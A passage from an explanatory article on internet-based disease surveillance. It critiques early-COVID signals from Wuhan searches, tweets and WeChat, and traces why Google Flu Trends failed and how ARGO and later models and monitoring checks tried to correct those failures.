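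The hospital data have similar weaknesses. Chen and colleagues counted between 7 and 37 data points per hospital up to early April 2020. Nsoesie and colleagues smoothed the data by drawing each part of the curve from the nearest 40% of the points. Two more peaks appeared, in late 2018 and mid-2019, when the share was 30%, and the peak in late 2019 disappeared when it was 80%. The 40% curve is also a poor guide to when any change began, because it started to fall in early December, while the counts dropped suddenly at the lockdown on 23 January.

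Nsoesie and colleagues also counted vehicles at a market and two railway stations. They reported that traffic there fell during the lockdown, as it did at the hospitals, but did not say whether it had risen the previous autumn. The autumn counts could have shown whether only the hospitals had become busier or the whole city had.

The strongest objection is the small estimated number of infections. In *Timing the SARS-CoV-2 index case in Hubei province*, Pekar, Worobey and colleagues (2021) estimated it without search or car-park data. They used 583 virus genomes from China to date the viruses' most recent common ancestor, then simulated epidemics to estimate how much earlier the first person had caught the virus. They concluded that it was circulating in November 2019 and possibly in October, "but not earlier". Their median estimate was nine infected people on 1 December, with a plausible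 range of 2 to 26, and hospital admissions did not increase until mid- to late December.

The estimate depends on the model, and the virus could have infected people earlier without starting a lasting epidemic. But in the simulations, outbreaks that died out never infected more than 44 people, far too few to fill car parks or change a whole city's searches. *Identifying the outbreak signal of COVID-19* has the same problem. It interprets a rapid rise in flu-like illness in November and December 2019 as a sign of early COVID-19 cases, but ordinary flu is a much more likely explanation.

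Nsoesie and colleagues similarly linked a small increase in searches in May 2020 to new clusters of cases in Wuhan. One of the two reports they cite concerned five patients from a single housing compound.

Health Policy Watch reported in 2025 that the World Health Organization's expert group could not determine when, where or how the virus first entered the human population. The criticisms show that these searches and car counts are not good evidence that anyone was infected in August 2019, but they do not rule out an infection that month.

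### Tweets about pneumonia in Europe

In *Early warnings of COVID-19 outbreaks across Europe from social media*, Lopreite, Panzarasa and colleagues (2021) made a more careful case for an early signal. They collected tweets containing the word "pneumonia" in seven languages and compared the weeks from 15 December 2019 to 21 January 2020 with the same weeks of the previous five winters. To reduce the effect of news, they removed tweets that linked to news articles, tweets from accounts with at least 2,000 followers, and tweets that mentioned "Coronavirus", "China" or "COVID". This left 4,765 tweets.

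The pattern of tweets differed from the previous winter's at the 5% significance level in five countries and at the 10% level in Poland, but not in Germany. Many of the users lived in regions that later reported early outbreaks, such as Lombardy, Madrid and Île-de-France. For comparison, Lopreite and colleagues mapped users who mentioned "Coronavirus", presumably because of the news. The number of these users in each region closely followed its population, with an R² of 0.97.

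This study is stronger than the one on Wuhan because it includes earlier winters and a contrasting term. Its regional evidence is less clear than it looks, though, because Lombardy, Madrid and Île-de-France have large populations, and a map of user numbers would highlight them for almost any word. The map of changes since the previous winter is more informative, but the article gives no figure for how closely those changes followed the size of the later outbreaks.

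News is also hard to rule out. China reported its pneumonia cases to the World Health Organization on 31 December, in the middle of the study period. If someone heard about them on television and tweeted "this pneumonia sounds frightening", the tweet would pass every filter. The study period lasted only 38 days, but the statistical test used windows of 50 to 70 days, so the windows must have included tweets from outside the period, possibly from late January, when coverage was much heavier.

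There may also have been too few patients. According to Terra Daily, the same World Health Organization group found that evidence was lacking for widespread infections in other countries before December 2019, which makes it unlikely that many Europeans had COVID-19 pneumonia in the second half of that month.

Lopreite and colleagues chose "pneumonia" because they already knew how the pandemic had begun, and they caution that the method cannot directly forecast an unknown disease. A monitoring system in 2019 would have had to track many symptoms. Tracking 100 symptoms in seven countries would require 700 tests each winter, and about 35 would be significant at the 5% level by chance.

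### "Feidian" on WeChat

In *Using WeChat, a Chinese Social Media App, for Early Detection* (2020), Wang, Wang and colleagues examined how often disease-related words appeared on WeChat. "Feidian", the Chinese abbreviation for SARS, became more common from 15 December 2019, about two weeks before the authorities in Wuhan announced the outbreak. Even a few patients could plausibly have caused this rise, because doctors who saw several unusual cases of pneumonia might have mentioned SARS to one another.

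The data do little to rule out coincidence. WeChat's public index covers only 90 days, so Wang and colleagues could not check whether the word also became more common in earlier Decembers. They could not read the posts, and they ran no statistical tests, partly because the outbreak was an isolated event. Seven of their keywords rose or spiked at some point in the 44 days before the announcement. Baidu searches for "Feidian" in the province did not rise until 30 December.

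The English abbreviation "SARS" also spiked on WeChat from 1 to 3 December. Wang and colleagues say it is unclear whether early cases caused this. Chen and colleagues are less strict about the WeChat study than about the Wuhan study. They present it as a good example of internet epidemiology and note that the spike coincided with the first confirmed patient's symptoms. But the spike peaked on 1 December, the day those symptoms began, which is too early for doctors to have examined that patient and suspected SARS. Either there were earlier patients or the match is a coincidence.

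### Pests that have not arrived

When an invasive pest has not yet reached a country, there are no occurrences there to study. Welvaert, Al-Ghattas and colleagues (2017), in *Limits of use of social media for monitoring biosecurity events*, used two harmless species found in Canberra as substitutes. The Bogong moth arrives in large numbers in spring, and residents know it well. The koel is a cuckoo that people often hear but seldom see. Because both return each year, the researchers could compare tweets about them with field surveys of moths and volunteers' bird counts.

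They tried three kinds of query. Scientific names found almost no tweets. Common names worked best, and 90% of the tweets found with the moth's name were relevant. Descriptions that avoided the name, such as "moth" with "invasion" or "plague", or "bird" with "annoying" and "call", found many more tweets, but the share that were relevant varied widely. The number of these tweets had no clear relationship with the surveys.

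The data were also more reliable for the familiar moth than for the koel. A newly arrived pest would be harder still to detect, because most people would not know its name and could only search by describing what they had seen. Descriptive searches did not track either species.

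## What happens when the model is put to use

If a model stays in use long enough, its target will occur again, and its users will find out whether the terms still track it. Google launched Flu Trends in November 2008 and published weekly US flu estimates until August 2015. In that time the estimates were badly wrong twice, first far too low and then far too high.

### Too low in 2009, too high in 2013

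In late April 2009, visits to American doctors for influenza-like illness (ILI) jumped as swine flu spread, but from May to August Google's national estimate stayed below the normal level for the time of year. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with official figures over ten flu seasons. The first version of the model produced the spring 2009 estimates below, and a revised version produced the rest. "Excess" means ILI above the level expected for the time of year, and R² is the square of the correlation.

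| Epidemic | Area | Official peak | Google's peak | Google's excess ÷ official excess | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009 | United States | 2.7% | 1.5% | 0.03 | 0.91 |
| Spring 2009 | Mid-Atlantic states | 4.9% | 1.4% | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Autumn 2009 | United States | 7.7% | 7.1% | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 2012–13 | United States | 6.1% | 10.6% | 2.68 | 0.90 |
| 2012–13 | Mid-Atlantic states | 5.7% | 13.0% | 2.08 | 0.86 |

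Correlation gave almost no warning of either failure. In spring 2009, the national estimates had a correlation of about 0.95 (R² = 0.91) but missed 97% of the excess illness. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, report a correlation of only 0.29 for the same wave. They started four weeks earlier and left out two weeks of intense media attention around the start of May. With so few weeks of data, the correlation depends heavily on which weeks the analyst includes.

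Google replaced the model in September 2009. It used basically the same method but added the pandemic's first months to the training data and allowed less common queries. The number of queries rose from about 40 to about 160, and only 11 were in both versions. Queries about flu complications and their symptoms fell from 48% of the model's search volume to 17%, while queries about flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69%. The revised model's estimates correlated at 0.945 with official figures in the first wave, but the model had been fitted to that wave. The autumn was a fairer test, and the model did well nationally then too.

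In February 2013, the journal *Nature* reported that Google was estimating more than double the official share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011, and had exceeded the official level by more than 50% in the 2011–12 season.

Google revised the model again in 2013 and 2014. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found that the last version was not a marked improvement. They note that Google never gave a reason for ending the service, but suspect that its reputation for overestimating flu contributed to the decision.

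### Official figures three weeks old

A nowcast is useful only if it is more accurate than an estimate from the official figures already available. Lazer and colleagues found that even three-week-old CDC data estimated current flu levels better than Google did. In their main comparison, Google's average error was 0.486 percentage points. A model using past CDC figures and the time of year had an average error of 0.311, and combining it with Google's estimates reduced the error to 0.232.

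*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) used an even simpler benchmark that repeats the most recent official figure. Between March 2007 and August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google. The benchmark works because flu levels usually change little from one week to the next.

Kandula and Shaman object that earlier critics had judged Google's estimates against final official figures, which aren't available when the estimates come out. Doctors' reports arrive late, so the CDC revises its first figures for weeks. Kandula and Shaman therefore measured the error in those first figures too. Excluding 2012–13, the mean squared error was 0.364 for Google and 0.143 for the CDC's first figures. Google's estimates came out several days sooner, so a moderately larger error might have been acceptable. In 2012–13,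 however, the errors were 5.847 and 0.175, so Google did far worse even after allowing for late reports.

### Competing explanations

Lazer and colleagues called the first version "part flu detector, part winter detector". Every epidemic in its training data had come in the usual season. Lazer and colleagues also cite the high school basketball query as a warning, but they wrongly suggest that Google's researchers removed such queries by hand. The cut-off at 45 queries had excluded the basketball query.

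Single queries provide better evidence. Cook and colleagues estimated flu levels separately from individual queries. Before the pandemic, the estimates from "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" all followed the official figures closely. During the pandemic, those from "symptoms of flu" still did, but those from the other two were much too low. Cook and colleagues add that people may search with different words in summer. People with mild illness also went to the doctor more readily in the pandemic's first weeks, which would have raised the official figures without any extra illness.

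Seasonal matches cannot explain the model's estimate for 2012–13 in the same way, because that season's epidemic came in winter, when a model that mostly detected winter should have produced an ordinary winter estimate.

Google's researchers blamed news coverage for the 2012–13 overestimate. Lazer and colleagues accept that coverage may have played a part, but argue that a single winter's panic cannot explain two years of high estimates. They also point out that the 2009 version had handled the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009. This second argument is weak because Google built that version in September 2009 using data from both periods, so it had been fitted to the searches people made during those scares.

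Lazer and colleagues think changes to Google's search service are a more likely cause of the errors in Google's flu estimates. In June 2011, Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone who searched for "flu" to also search for flu treatments. In February 2012, it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough", which might prompt searches about the difference between a cold and the flu. Searches on both subjects closely followed these errors.

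The timing fits, but Lazer and colleagues found those searches with Google Correlate, and their match with about two years of errors could itself be a coincidence. Google also reported 86 changes to its search service in June and July 2012 alone, so some change would have preceded almost any failure.

Lampos, Miller and colleagues could test the model more directly in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs* (2015) because some of them worked at Google and had the search data. They rebuilt the original method and refitted it before each season. The rebuilt model overestimated flu in 2011–12. For 21 weeks of that season, the query "rsv", which refers to a different respiratory virus, supplied an average of 24.5% of the model's estimate. "Flu symptoms" supplied 17.5%, and "benzonatate", a cough medicine, supplied 6.2%.

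In 2012–13, the rebuilt model's average error was only 9.5% of the official rate. People had seen the same news that winter, so coverage alone did not make a huge overestimate inevitable. The result is compatible with the changes to search having had an effect, since the rebuilt model was refitted with data from the 2011–12 season, after most of those changes. The rebuilt model could also have done better simply because it used better queries.

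### What a coincident event could have caused

Coincident-event matches probably explain little of this record. Training on four seasons protected the first version fairly well against one-off events. If a query about a film had got into the model, it would have lowered the 2009 estimates, because people would have stopped searching for the film by then. But Cook and colleagues found that all but one of the query categories gave estimates that were too low, including those about real symptoms.

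A coincidence is even less likely to have caused the later overestimates, because the unrelated subject would have had to become popular again and stay popular for about two years.

The risk was greater for the revised version, because Google had added one heavily reported pandemic to its training data and relaxed its selection criteria. The requirement to match earlier seasons still offered some protection. It excluded "swine flu", a very popular search in 2009 that had not tracked flu levels in previous years. Google never published the full list of queries for either version, so outside researchers cannot rule out other coincidences.

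### Refitting the model as official figures arrive

Google updated its model about once a year at most. Refitting it every week would have let it adjust for its recent errors. Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, tested this with a model that used past flu levels and Google's estimates. Its average error on new weeks was 16.0% to 52.7% lower than that of a similar model that used only past flu levels, depending on the length of the training period. Estimates that are poor by themselves can still add useful information to official figures.

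Kandula and Shaman corrected Google's published estimates with a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees. Its inputs were the official figures for the last three weeks and Google's estimates for the current week and the three before it. The table compares mean squared errors, using a standard forecast from official figures alone as the benchmark.

| Seasons | Official figures alone | Google's estimate | Corrected estimate |
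|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 to 2014–15, without 2012–13 | 0.301 | 0.382 | 0.215 |
| 2012–13 | 0.431 | 5.753 | 0.617 |

The correction removed 89% of the error in 2012–13, but the estimates were still worse than those made without search data. Random forests provide part of the protection because they cannot produce an estimate higher than the highest value in their training data. This prevents absurd overestimates, but it would also make them underestimate an epidemic worse than any in that data. Mesquita and colleagues saw this in their own flu models, where random forests did especially badly on the severe 2018 outbreak.

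### Adding past values with ARGO

ARGO, short for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", combines past official figures with individual search terms instead of a single ready-made search estimate. Yang, Santillana and Kou, in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (2015), give the formula as

yₜ = μ + Σ αⱼyₜ₋ⱼ + Σ βᵢXᵢ,ₜ + εₜ

Here yₜ is the logit of the official flu rate in week t, and yₜ₋ⱼ is its value j weeks earlier, for each of the previous 52 weeks. Xᵢ,ₜ is the logarithm of the search frequency of term i, for 100 terms from Google Correlate. The constant μ and the weights α and β come from the data, and εₜ is the error. The model repeats the same steps every week:

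1. Take the most recent 104 weeks of data.
2. Find the weights that minimise the squared error plus the LASSO penalty, λ(Σ|αⱼ| + Σ|βᵢ|).
3. Enter the official figures up to last week and this week's searches to estimate the current rate.
4. When the next official figure arrives, move the 104-week window forward and refit.

ARGO used an average of 14 of the 100 search terms each week. Yang and colleagues tested it on data from March 2009 to July 2015. The table gives each method's typical error (root mean squared error) as a multiple of the error from repeating last week's official figure.

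| Method | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Last three official figures | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.19 |
| Last three official figures and Flu Trends | 0.91 | 0.58 | 1.28 |
| Flu Trends | 2.22 | 0.77 | 4.45 |

Past flu levels make any model look accurate, so it helps to check separately whether the model gets the weekly changes right. Over the whole period, changes in ARGO's estimates correlated at 0.76 with changes in the official rate, compared with 0.39 for the model based on three past figures, so the searches helped detect rises and falls. But when swine flu appeared in late April 2009, past flu levels pulled ARGO's estimate too low. ARGO corrected the error the following week by giving more weight to searches.

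ARGO's term lists also show that an epidemic at an unusual time of year can help exclude terms that merely follow the same seasonal pattern as flu. The first list, based on data up to March 2009, included "march vacation" and "basketball standings". When Yang and colleagues repeated the search with data up to May 2010, which included the pandemic, they got mostly flu-related terms.

Refitting on a recent 104-week window removes outdated search habits from the training data, but it also removes earlier epidemics that would expose a false match, because the window normally contains only two flu seasons. ARGO is partly protected because its second list of terms came from more than six years of data and the window only sets the weights. An analyst who also reselected the terms from each two-year window would lose this protection.

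### The 2015 nonlinear model

Lampos and colleagues also tried to fix the original method's habit of adding all the queries together. Their model works in four steps:

1. Keep the queries with a correlation of at least 0.5 with flu in the training data, and use an elastic net to select among them.
2. Sort the selected queries into ten groups with similarly shaped curves.
3. Fit a Gaussian process in which each group makes its own contribution to the estimate. The contribution can follow a curve, so doubling the searches need not double it.
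4. Combine the result with past official figures.

A sudden rise in one query has less effect in this design unless the rest of its group rises too. Over five seasons, the average error was 20.4% of the official rate for the rebuilt Google method, 11.9% for the elastic net and 10.8% for the Gaussian process. Adding official figures that were two weeks old reduced the Gaussian process's error to 7.3%, measured over four seasons.

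The more accurate model still relied on a seasonal match. In the eight weeks around the peak of the 2012–13 season, the group containing "nba injury report" supplied 62.3% of the estimate, and the main flu group supplied 31.5%. Lampos and colleagues explain that the basketball query is a very good indicator of winter. The model's error in those weeks was 14.9%, less than half that of the elastic net, so nobody judging it by accuracy would have noticed the problem, although a flu epidemic in July might have revealed it.

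### Warning signs in a running model

An analyst can check whether one term is driving the estimate by removing each term in turn and measuring how much the result changes. The rebuilt Google model had 66 queries in 2011–12, so equal shares would have been about 1.5% each, but "rsv" had 16 times that. In the elastic net, the largest share was 3.1%, for "ear thermometer". A large share doesn't prove there is an error, but it is a reason to investigate that term first.

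The analyst should also estimate the target separately from each important term and plot the estimates together. If terms that used to agree begin to separate, as the flu and bronchitis queries did in 2009, the relationship between at least one of them and the target has changed. This check does not require new official figures, so it can give the earliest warning. The analyst can also record how much the model relies on each term over time, as Mesquita and colleagues did for COVID-19. They give "loss of smell" as an example of a search that lost predictive value as public perceptions and testing changed.

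A third sign is that the errors stay in one direction. If high and low errors were equally likely and independent, the chance of eight in a row in the same direction would be 1 in 128. But errors usually carry over from week to week, so the analyst should compare the current run with the longest one in the model's test period. Lazer and colleagues found that Google's error in one week helped to predict its error in the next, so regular recalibration could have removed much of the error.

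The monitoring record should also include the timing and height of each peak, the total excess illness, and the error from repeating the last official figure. If repeating that figure has a smaller error than the model for several months, the search data are making the estimate worse.

### Search data in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers still depend on Google Trends. The public site sets a term's highest point in the chosen period to 100 (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Google Trends*), which can break a model already in use. If a new epidemic doubles a term's previous record share of searches, the new peak becomes 100 and the old one drops to 50. In a model fitted to the old scale, the new peak would count as no higher than the last. The analyst has to download the whole period again and refit the model.

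Downloads can also differ from day to day, because Google calculates the index from a sample of searches. Yang and colleagues downloaded the same terms on 25 days in April 2015 and got varying estimates of flu. Averaging several downloads should reduce this variation.

In July 2025, Google (2025) announced a test version of an API that lets programs request Trends data directly. Its values are not rescaled to 100, so an analyst can add new weeks without downloading the old ones again. Google limits the test to selected developers. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Trends API (Alpha) Launching* (2025), the data cover a rolling five years and end about 48 hours before the request. In December 2026, a five-year window would exclude the 2009 pandemic and the first waves of COVID-19. These are some of the best tests for seasonal matches, and researchers need the longer history on the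 public site to use them.

European law also requires Google to share search data with competing search engines (Schwartz, 2026, *Google European Search Dataset Licensing Program*). The requirement is meant to promote competition, not to support disease research.

Recent disease models still use the methods developed after Flu Trends. For COVID-19, Mesquita and colleagues adapted ARGO to use four weeks of past cases and searches from up to three weeks earlier. They trained it 142 times across the pandemic, on 12 weeks of data each time. Using only the group of terms they associated with cases worked better than using the full list, as was true for flu. But 12 weeks may contain only one wave, which makes each model vulnerable to coincident events. Their data end in May 2023 because changes in how the United States reported cases made later figures very difficult to use for training.

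Chatbots could change search data again. Marsh (2026), in *We Need Google Trends for AI*, argues that researchers need similar data on what people ask AI tools. For disease tracking, the main question is whether people with symptoms switch to chatbots faster than other users. If 30% of symptom searches moved to chatbots while total searches fell by 10%, the symptom terms' share would fall by 22% (0.7/0.9 = 0.78) with no change in illness. AI answers on the search page could also lower that share if they make follow-up searches unnecessary, or raise it if they suggest new ones. Weekly refitting could adjust to a gradual change, but after a sudden one the estimates would be wrong until enough new official figures arrived.
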